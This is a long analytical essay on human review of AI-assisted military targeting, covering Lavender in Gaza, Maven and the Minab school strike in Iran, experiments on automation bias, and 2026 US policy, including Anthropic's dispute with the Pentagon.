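Lavender also had a threshold. At its peak the list held 37,000 names, but the officers said the number kept changing with how broadly the army defined a militant. A broader definition put more civil defence workers and police officers on the list.

### Twenty seconds a name

According to the officers, the army checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand about two weeks into the war and found about 90% of them correct. It then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer described having "zero added-value as a human" and spending about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

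Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. Ten officers could finish in two twelve-hour shifts each.

The same ten officers could have spent five minutes on every name and finished in about 26 days. Some of the urgency was real, because a person's location goes out of date quickly. But whether someone belongs to Hamas doesn't usually change in an afternoon, and the war went on for two years. If the 20-second figure was typical, the army chose a short check even though it had the staff for a longer one.

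More time would have achieved little without more information. Checking that the target was a man could rule out only the women whom Lavender had marked by mistake. The officers said that Lavender also wrongly marked militants' relatives, men who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. Most of these people would pass the check however long an officer spent on it. To catch these mistakes, an officer needed to see why Lavender had marked the person, which the new procedure did not require.

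### What an error rate of 10% means

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender had marked 3,700 people by mistake. The estimate came from a small sample, so the true number could be quite different. For a sample of 300, the 95% margin of error would give a range from about 6.6% to 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. If the army broadened its definition of a militant after the check, the error rate probably rose.

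Wrongly marking 3,700 of Gaza's approximately 2.3 million inhabitants is a false-alarm rate of only about 0.16%. As in the search for tanks, a low false-alarm rate can still produce many false reports.

The sample was also an inadequate test because it reportedly measured whether a person had a connection to Hamas. Hamas also ran ministries, and working for one does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

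Nobody knows how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked. The officers said a separate tracking system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a marked man entered his family home, and the army often bombed the home at night. They said that in the early weeks the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Under that allowance, a strike on one wrongly listed man could kill his whole family. Sometimes the targeted man had left before the bomb fell.

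### The Israeli denial

The Israeli military replied that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently, and it denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

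The first part of the denial is hard to believe. In a February 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, a colonel who led AI work at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described using machine learning to find Hamas commanders during the 2021 fighting. The software started with known members and ranked other people by how closely they resembled them. The colonel, whose talk the Guardian reported in 2024, also said that people made the decisions, which is consistent with both the military's account and Abraham's.

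The rest is harder to judge because anonymous testimony is the only public basis for the 37,000 names, the 10% error rate, the manual check and the allowance for civilian deaths, and the 20-second figure comes from a single officer. The officers had direct experience, and their accounts broadly agree. The military's statement about its rules may also be true, because a busy unit could spend only 20 seconds on the independent examination they require. The testimony is good evidence of how some units worked early in the war, but it doesn't show what was typical across the army. Records of when officers opened and approved each name would settle much of the dispute, if the military kept them and chose to release them.

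### A thousand targets on the first day in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was among those killed on the first day.

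Reports differ on how many of those targets software chose. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Anthropic's language model Claude, built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026) describes a smaller role for AI in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Former officials told him that the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites came from a list that people had compiled over decades. Claude scanned and summarised documents, while Maven could suggest targets and cut planning time from hours or days to minutes.

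Albergotti's version is more plausible for bases and other fixed sites, which the United States had been watching for years and did not need to discover. The two accounts may describe the same work. Software could "suggest" 1,000 targets by retrieving database entries that people had made long before, ranking them and matching them to missiles. It would repeat any mistakes in those entries much faster than a planner who opened them one by one.

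### Eighty-six seconds, or three hours

One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. This is a useful starting point but a poor estimate of the time actually spent on each target, because a military campaign has more than one reviewer and most of the checking can happen before it starts.

| Assumed review of 1,000 targets | Time per target |
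|---|---|
| One reviewer, working for all 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| Ten reviewers on duty throughout the 24 hours | 14 minutes |
| One reviewer, after others settled 900 of the targets in advance | 14 minutes for each of the other 100 |
| Fifty reviewers, working 12 hours a day for the two days before | 72 minutes |
| Twenty reviewers, working 8 hours a day for the 20 days before | 3.2 hours |

Nobody has published the number of reviewers. Albergotti reports that people would have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike and that military lawyers scrutinised the underlying list, so the average review almost certainly took longer than 86 seconds. But if fifty analysts spent an hour on each target and one commander then had to approve all 1,000 in a day, the commander would still have only 86 seconds for each. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told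 O'Connor that the time operators had to review targets was "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure.

The pace fell after the first day. The other 12,000 targets of the first month averaged a little over 400 a day, which would give a single reviewer working around the clock about three and a half minutes for each. But a campaign uses up its long-prepared targets as it goes. By July the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the list was mostly exhausted. Targets that analysts found during the war had been checked less beforehand, so the time available to review them on the day mattered more.

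### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, in the southern Iranian city of Minab, stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, in a building that had once been part of the base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes how the site changed between 2013 and 2016. Workers put up a fence, removed the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. A sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school also had an online presence for years.

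The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the American armed forces with target data, still listed the building as part of the base. An analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but never corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 a government auditor pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

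The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, some three years after the fence was built, and should already have shown a separate compound. Newer photographs alone might therefore not have exposed the error. Reviewers needed to compare images from different years or question the label, and Albergotti points out that someone working from outdated information had little reason to do either.

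Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). How much time this saved is unknown, but it may not have been much. For example, if 400 of the first day's 1,000 targets had carried a warning and each check had taken half an hour, twenty analysts could have finished in ten hours. The United States and Israel had chosen the date of the attack, so they could have delayed it by ten hours, or by a week.

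American and Israeli strikes began across Iran at 9:45 a.m. local time. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) quotes the provincial governor saying the school was hit an hour later, while Just Security puts the strike between 10:00 and 10:45. Classes were in session. After the first explosion, the principal reportedly moved pupils to an inner prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and a second missile hit that room. The missiles were Tomahawks, which only the United States was known to be using in the war. Just Security counts three missiles that hit the compound, and other reports count two that hit the school itself.

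The death tolls also conflict.

| Source | Reported deaths |
|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor's final count | 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents |
| Just Security | At least 165 pupils, teachers and parents |
| Iranian state media, as cited in July | 168 children and 14 teachers |

The prosecutor's count is the most believable because it breaks down the victims, down to the bus driver, and because a government that wanted to exaggerate would hardly have given a lower figure than its own media had broadcast. It lists 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils, although most reports call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school. The breakdown appears in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) by Crust News, a small and openly partisan outlet, but O'Connor gives the same totals for all victims and for children.

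### People, or reliance on AI

The missiles that struck the school hit the building they were aimed at, but the entry describing that building was at least ten years out of date. Nothing in the published reports suggests that recognition software misidentified an image of the school as a barracks. A more accurate recogniser could have made a difference only if someone had used it to check the entry.

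Albergotti therefore blames people, and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. An internet search could have found the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, said that commanders had no excuse for failing to verify their intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected career that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people to do it as early as 2017.

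Later reports give AI a larger role. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that Pentagon investigators had found flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. No one has explained publicly what the investigators meant by overreliance. Planners might have assumed that a target displayed in Maven had already been checked. Just Security raises a similar possibility, that software could have "laundered" the old label into the strike plan by making it look like the result of analysis. Or a language model might have summarised a file without mentioning its age.

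The evidence for human failures is much stronger than the evidence for overreliance on the software. The stale entry, the unconnected tool and the bypassed warnings have all been described in some detail, while the claim of overreliance rests on a few words from an unpublished document. If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, planners overrode a correct warning from the software, which is the opposite of automation bias. It is closer to the case of the Vincennes, whose officers had the airliner's true altitude on a console.

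Software could still have contributed by making it possible to strike more targets. Suppose one entry in every 500 is as badly wrong as Minab's. A raid on 50 targets would probably include no such entry, but the first day's 1,000 would include about two and the month's 13,000 about 26. An army that strikes faster has to make its records more accurate, or check more of them, to keep such mistakes from increasing. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which copies existing work can speed up this kind of error.

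### An unpublished inquiry

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike, but Iran is unlikely to have been responsible because it has no Tomahawks. Within two weeks, a preliminary military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible. The Pentagon then began a fuller investigation, and investigators interviewed people involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The investigators had nearly finished by October, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers reportedly told staff to hold the report until after the elections of 3 November. It was still unpublished on 26 November.

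A United Nations fact-finding mission published its conclusions in September. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident. It considered the school "clearly identifiable" and the failure to update the database more than negligence. The State Department dismissed the findings as not credible.

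Just Security had argued earlier that the strike probably violated the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, but that a war crime would require intent and knowledge, which an outdated database entry does not show. It considered a court-martial for dereliction of duty more realistic. Later reports of bypassed warnings weaken the argument's assumption that nobody had been warned. But a warning that an entry was old would not have told officials that the building was a school. A prosecutor would need to know what each official saw on the screen and who decided to proceed.

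Some targeting experts want software to compare the target database with public maps such as Google's and flag discrepancies for a person to examine. This would be cheap and would very likely have flagged the school. But the platform was already giving warnings, and officials could ignore them. Another warning would help only if the system refused to release a target until someone had dealt with it, or if commanders had to answer for the warnings they ignored.

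### The Chinese ship

In another incident during the war, officials caught an error in time, and this one, unlike the error at Minab, did begin with AI. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the incident that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made it look like checked work. Aircraft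 were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials went back to the underlying intelligence, instead of rereading the report, and called the operation off. The account comes from four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

### Time, information and refusal in the two wars

The Israeli officers said that the time spent reviewing each target fell steeply. In earlier wars, they said, the army treated only senior militants as human targets, and an officer had to go through a long process of cross-checking the evidence against each one. With Lavender, the same decision about a junior militant could take 20 seconds. If the testimony is accurate, this is the clearest loss of reviewing time in the history of these systems. Unlike a Patriot crew, the officers had no incoming missile forcing them to decide quickly. For Iran, the public evidence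 shows that planning became faster, but not that reviewers spent less time on each target than in earlier American campaigns.

**Information.** Officers in Gaza had once built the case against a target themselves, but they could reportedly approve a name without seeing why Lavender had chosen it, which also eroded their oversight. Reviewers in the Iran campaign had poor information too, but this was a long-standing problem in American targeting. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners reportedly relied on an outdated map, and in the mid-2010s some American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. Maven was a fast system that relied on records that were already unreliable. Extra reviewers gave little protection, because a lawyer, an analyst and a commander who all read the same wrong entry are likely to reach the same wrong answer, as the two Patriot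 batteries did with the F/A-18.

**Power to refuse.** One of Abraham's officers recalled superiors shouting for more targets. Nobody has reported that the army punished officers for rejecting a name, but an officer under that pressure would find it hard to reject many without evidence to point to. American commanders had more freedom to refuse. They could ask for target vetting, a separate check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Vetting is optional, though, and it remains unclear whether anyone asked for it at Minab. The boarding party's recall shows that American officers could still stop an operation at a late stage. At Minab they apparently had the authority to stop, a warning and, before the war began, enough time, but they went ahead.

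## Experiments of the 2020s on whether human review catches machine errors

Nobody outside the Israeli and American militaries can work out how many wrong targets their reviewers caught in Gaza or Iran, because the target lists and the reviewers' refusals are secret. In an experiment, researchers decide which advice is wrong, so they can count the errors people catch. Several experiments have imitated military targeting, with results that seem to conflict. Volunteers usually gave in to a robot that answered at random, while Israeli military personnel trusted a targeting system less than they trusted human analysts. However, a reviewer who distrusts a machine may still be bad at telling when it is wrong.

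### What the catch rate does to a target list

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer catches 30 of the wrong ones and rejects 45 of the 900 correct ones. That leaves 70 wrong targets and 855 correct ones, so 7.6% of the approved targets are wrong, compared with 10% before the review.

The table varies the number of errors the reviewer catches and keeps the 45 mistaken rejections.

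| Wrong targets caught, out of 100 | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.5% |
| 10 | 90 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 70 | 7.6% |
| 50 | 50 | 5.5% |
| 70 | 30 | 3.4% |
| 90 | 10 | 1.2% |

A reviewer who catches no wrong targets but rejects some correct ones makes the list slightly worse, because wrong targets then make up a larger share of it. To halve the original share of wrong targets from 10% to 5%, the reviewer would have to catch 55 of the 100 wrong targets.

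The number of wrong approvals depends as much on the length of the target list as on the share of errors reviewers catch. If the software nominated 10,000 targets with the same 10% error rate, reviewers would have to catch 93% of the errors to keep wrong approvals at 70.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the reviewer's work. If the army approved every target, 900 of the 1,000 decisions would be correct. With the reviewer, only 885 are correct (855 approvals and 30 rejections), but 30 fewer wrong targets get through. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to attack a wrong target than to miss a good one.

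### A robot that answered at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey pictures for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had unlimited time to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

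When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% of the time online. In the laboratory, their first answers were right in 72% of trials, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 54% of the time. Online, accuracy fell from 65% to 41%.

When the robot was wrong, laboratory participants had started with the right answer 72% of the time, but they kept a right answer in only about 47% of disagreements. Multiplying these averages gives an estimate that they caught about 34% of the robot's errors (0.72 × 0.47). The estimate for online participants is about 20%. Participants also rejected about 9% of the robot's correct answers in the laboratory and 15% online. If the same rates held for the list of 1,000 nominations, about 7% of the targets the laboratory group approved would be wrong, as would about 9% of those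 the online group approved.

The participants' decisions to switch were more reasonable than they appear. The symbol had gone by the time the robot spoke, so they could check its answer only against their memory. If a participant is 65% sure of an answer and believes the robot is right 80% of the time, the robot's disagreement lowers the chance that the participant is right to 32% (0.13 ÷ 0.41), and the participant should switch. Their mistake was to believe the robot was good at the task. It had introduced itself as fallible, and participants received no feedback on its accuracy or their own, yet in the online experiment people rated it as better at the task than themselves. An operator whose recogniser reports more confidence than its accuracy justifies is in much the same position.

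### Friend or foe in nine countries and at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. The researchers then gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random, and let them change their answer. They told participants that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this source was either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could check the advice for themselves, at least in the easier rounds.

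People changed their answers after 23% of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Their conclusion is plausible, but the figures count all switches, including those to the right answer.

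In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the civilians switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were 18% for civilians and 8% for cadets.

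Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as aversion to algorithms. That figure is probably far too high, because they counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer. The number of trials analyzed almost exactly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis apparently includes rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice from the AI and kept the same answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

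The gap between cadets and civilians is more convincing because it remained after adjusting for practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. The paper suggests that West Point's training may explain the gap, but the study did not assign anyone to be trained, and people who choose an army career may differ from other students in ways the survey didn't measure.

### Israeli personnel and Australian trainees

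The largest experiment with military personnel is evidence against automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers rebuilt the interface of a real AI targeting system and tested its effect on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers, Shereshevsky, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference.

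This is good evidence that soldiers don't defer to a machine just because it is a machine, but much weaker evidence that they catch its errors. A reviewer who distrusted the software and rejected 200 of the 1,000 nominations at random would, on average, approve 80 wrong targets and 720 good ones, the same error rate as before. More information made people as willing to approve the system's targets as the officers' targets, but whether that is an improvement depends on which targets were right. Shereshevsky warns against reading too much into a single study.

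For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, the Australian team of Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues filmed actors approaching a soldier while carrying a rifle, handgun, camera or phone. In 2024 the team showed the clips to 81 trainee officers, who played a gunner 500 metres away and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

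The labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need them, so they darkened and blurred it for the last 27 trainees. Correct decisions fell from 78% to 69%, but the labels still made no significant difference. With so few people in the blurred round, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The labels also failed to prevent a serious mistake by the trainees. The team's estimates imply that, even in clear footage, trainees shot a person in military clothing holding a camera about two times in three, whether the label was right or wrong. The researchers blame the camera's unusual shape. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that trainees may have ignored the labels because the briefing told them that labels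 could be wrong. If so, the warning protected them from wrong labels but also stopped them from benefiting from correct ones.

### How far volunteers stand in for operators

A later experiment by Horowitz and Kahn casts doubt on their argument that there was no reason to expect the public to identify aircraft differently from the fairly junior personnel who do it in practice. In the practice rounds, civilians got 52% right, barely better than tossing a coin, while cadets got 77%. People who can't do the task have good reason to take advice, so trained operators would probably be less likely than civilian volunteers to accept a wrong answer they could check.

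In other ways, the experiments are likely to overstate how well people catch machine errors. Participants made 10 or 12 decisions, not hundreds a day for weeks, and no superior was demanding more targets. They also knew that researchers were studying them. About half of the advice in the Holbrook and West Point experiments was wrong, far more than an operator would expect from a working system, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In a 2005 experiment with simulated luggage, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of the objects they were looking for when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did.

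In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, participants questioned a robot adviser's moral authority, and none described following it blindly. Such self-reports are no substitute for testing whether people defer to machines, because people don't always notice what has swayed them and few would describe themselves as blind followers.

Cadets and trainee officers are the best stand-ins tested so far for operators of target recognition systems, but they are students. A better test would have experienced targeting staff review real imagery for whole shifts, with machine errors kept rare.

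### When a human check lowers accuracy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. For decisions between fixed options, such as approving a target, this shortfall was 0.27.

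Whether people and AI did better together depended heavily on which was better alone. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the same researchers asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine.

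The pattern seems to hold for newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to gather 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. They fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35, though only 171 of the results allowed this second comparison.

Human review is therefore most useful while people are better than the software, as human analysts were in the 2024 figures for Maven. Once a recogniser becomes better than its reviewers, their corrections may lower its overall accuracy. Review might still be worthwhile, because a reviewer who makes more errors overall than the software can still prevent some wrongful attacks.

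Better software also tends to make reviewers less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose the 100 errors on the list fall to 20 and the reviewer, now used to good nominations, catches only 10% of them. Then 18 wrong targets get through instead of 70, so bystanders are safer even though the reviewer catches only two errors. But if snow or a new sensor brings back the 100 errors and the reviewer still catches 10%, 90 get through.

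### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One popular remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the software's recommendation. Participants in both the Holbrook and West Point experiments did this, but Holbrook's still deferred to the software most of the time, so deciding first offers little protection if reviewers can quietly change their decision.

If their first answers had been final, Holbrook's laboratory participants would have caught 72% of the robot's errors instead of 34%, but they would also have rejected 28% of its correct answers. On the list of 1,000, that would cut the share of wrong targets to about 4%, but the army would lose about 250 correct ones. Few commanders would accept this, so a more practical rule would be to record the first answer and send every disagreement to a second reviewer who hasn't seen either answer.

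Holbrook and colleagues suggest forcing people to deliberate before the AI gives its advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. The result is encouraging, but planning meals is very different from reviewing a target list.

### More time and better evidence

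A minimum review time would at least stop an army from cutting reviews to a few seconds. At five minutes each, 1,000 nominations would take ten reviewers a little over eight hours. But Holbrook's participants had nothing to look at while they decided, and unlimited time didn't prevent their errors.

The evidence on whether AI explanations help is mixed. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In 2026, they found that people gained more from AI that provided explanations, but they caution that such comparisons can't establish cause. Kahn and colleagues, summarising other research, say that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that the most effective designs get people to verify the output independently.

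West Point cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of advice as extensively tested. Giving more weight to well-tested advice would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right. An army should therefore tell its operators that a recogniser is well tested only if it has been tested in the conditions they are working in.

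The most useful evidence to show a reviewer is probably whatever could prove the target nomination wrong, such as the original image, its date and anything nearby that doesn't fit. A reviewer can't check a confidence score of 90%, but one who sees that the photograph is seven years old has a reason to ask for another.

### Planted errors and refusal rates

An army could measure the share of errors its reviewers catch as the researchers did, by planting known errors on the list. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. None of the military experiments tested whether planted errors make reviewers more careful, though Wolfe's finding about rare objects suggests that they might, because reviewers would see errors more often.

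It takes hundreds of planted errors to estimate a reviewer's catch rate well. If a reviewer catches six of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The planted errors also have to resemble the mistakes the system makes, because a reviewer who spots every tractor labelled as a tank might still miss a school listed as a barracks. And the software must prevent any attack on a planted target that somebody approves.

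Counting refusals is easier but much less informative. The reviewer in the main example rejects 75 of the 1,000 nominations. A reviewer who rejected 75 at random would have the same refusal rate but catch only seven or eight errors. Refusals are still worth tracking over time, because a fall from 7.5% to 1% while the software and its targets stay the same would be a reason to investigate.

### Sending only doubtful cases to people

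Reviewers could also spend more time on the nominations with the lowest confidence scores. Suppose they have 1,000 minutes to review 1,000 nominations, 100 of which are errors, and would catch 30 errors by spending one minute on each nomination. They could instead spend five minutes on each of the 200 nominations with the lowest scores. If those 200 include 60 of the errors, and the extra time lets reviewers catch 70% of them, they catch 42.

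Some evidence supports dividing the work this way. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments from before mid-2023 that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The average result was positive but could have been due to chance. Their 2026 analysis links dividing the work to better results, but it does not establish cause either.

The weakness of this approach is that it depends on accurate confidence scores. If the software gives most of its errors high scores, and only 20 of the 100 are among the doubtful cases, the same reviewers stop just 14. The out-of-date entry for the school in Minab might not have looked doubtful. The approach also leaves the other 800 targets without human review, so armies that promise human approval of every attack could use it only to decide which targets to review for longer.

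### Training, and switching the software off

Training is promising, since cadets did better than civilians, but a short course on AI could backfire if Horowitz and Kahn are right that people with a little knowledge of AI trust it most. Practice at the task itself may matter more. In their experiment, people with perfect practice scores switched their answers after 18% of AI recommendations, while those who got everything wrong in practice switched after more than 25%.

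*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found in three experiments that people followed noticeably wrong AI advice and kept making the same kind of error after the researchers removed the AI. Soldiers who switch off a faulty algorithm may therefore need retraining before they can safely do its work.

### The case that people remain decisive

Many officers deny that the human role is becoming a formality. Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). An article in JUSTICE likewise states that only a commander in the Israeli military can make the final decision to use force. A former Navy intelligence officer wrote for Georgia Tech (2026) that automated systems work well only with extensive infrastructure and skilled personnel.

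Others argue that automation gives people more time for judgment. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that, "in a perfect world", AI would handle technical details and let people spend more time on questions such as whether an attack is lawful. This hope is reasonable, since analysts used to spend much of their time searching empty ground.

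The experiments give this side some support. West Point cadets rarely switched to wrong advice they could check, and the Israeli personnel were warier of the system than of human analysts. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to review Lavender's targets are probably wrong. Citing the Washington Post, they attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels commanders chose to accept. If they are right, the people who set the rules are to blame rather than inattentive reviewers, and a better interface wouldn't solve the problem.

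Holbrook's participants made every final decision themselves, but having the final say doesn't guarantee that people will catch the machine's errors. The experiments didn't measure whether people use the time that software saves to think harder about each target. The US Air Force tried out Maven in a July 2025 exercise to speed up decisions and "reduce cognitive load", according to Military Times' *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets* (2025). Cognitive load may not fall if the number of targets rises too. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgment could then become a matter of procedure.

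Shereshevsky, whose experiment found no automation bias, worries more about the number of targets than about reviewers trusting the software too much. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often attacked fewer targets than the law allowed, partly because they couldn't find or process more. Software that nominates 50 targets a day removes that limit. Even a reviewer who caught every error would then approve far more attacks, each causing civilian deaths that the law permits. Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany have therefore proposed stricter limits on civilian harm in strikes that rely on such software, for example by presuming a strike illegal if the expected harm exceeds a fixed threshold.

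## American rules on the human role in 2026

In 2026 the American government changed several rules on how much of a targeting decision a person makes. Most of the known changes either removed limits set outside the Pentagon or ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its own. None abolished the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has been in Directive 3000.09 since 2012.

### "Any lawful use"

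On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI vendors to let it deploy their models for "any lawful use". In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) reads the order as a sign that the department would also reconsider its own earlier restraints.

Before the order, a company could sell a model on condition that nobody used it in a weapon that picks its own targets. American law doesn't prohibit such weapons, and the directive allows them after a senior review. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the main remaining limits are therefore the law of war and a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. The order didn't change what operators see on their screens.

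### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, whose language model Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, the fourth day of the war with Iran, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

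Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that Amodei said he was concerned customers could use the models for mass surveillance or in autonomous armed drones. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, gives a technical reason for caution about such drones: developers train these models instead of programming them, and can't reliably predict what they will do in conditions unlike their training. The Air Force recogniser that was right a quarter of the time after its viewing angle changed had the same weakness.

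The Pentagon was concerned that a supplier who disapproved of a mission might alter the model so that it wouldn't do the work. Bondar and Mande of CSIS make a related argument that the government should own the software that coordinates drones, so that no chief executive's decision can interrupt it.

The Pentagon has a point that a supplier's contract is a poor place for a rule about weapons, because it binds only one company and the government can buy from another. The government did this when it signed a contract with OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Google's withdrawal from Maven had also delayed the project but not stopped it. Still, Anthropic's terms were stricter than the directive, because they prohibited a use for which the directive only requires a review.

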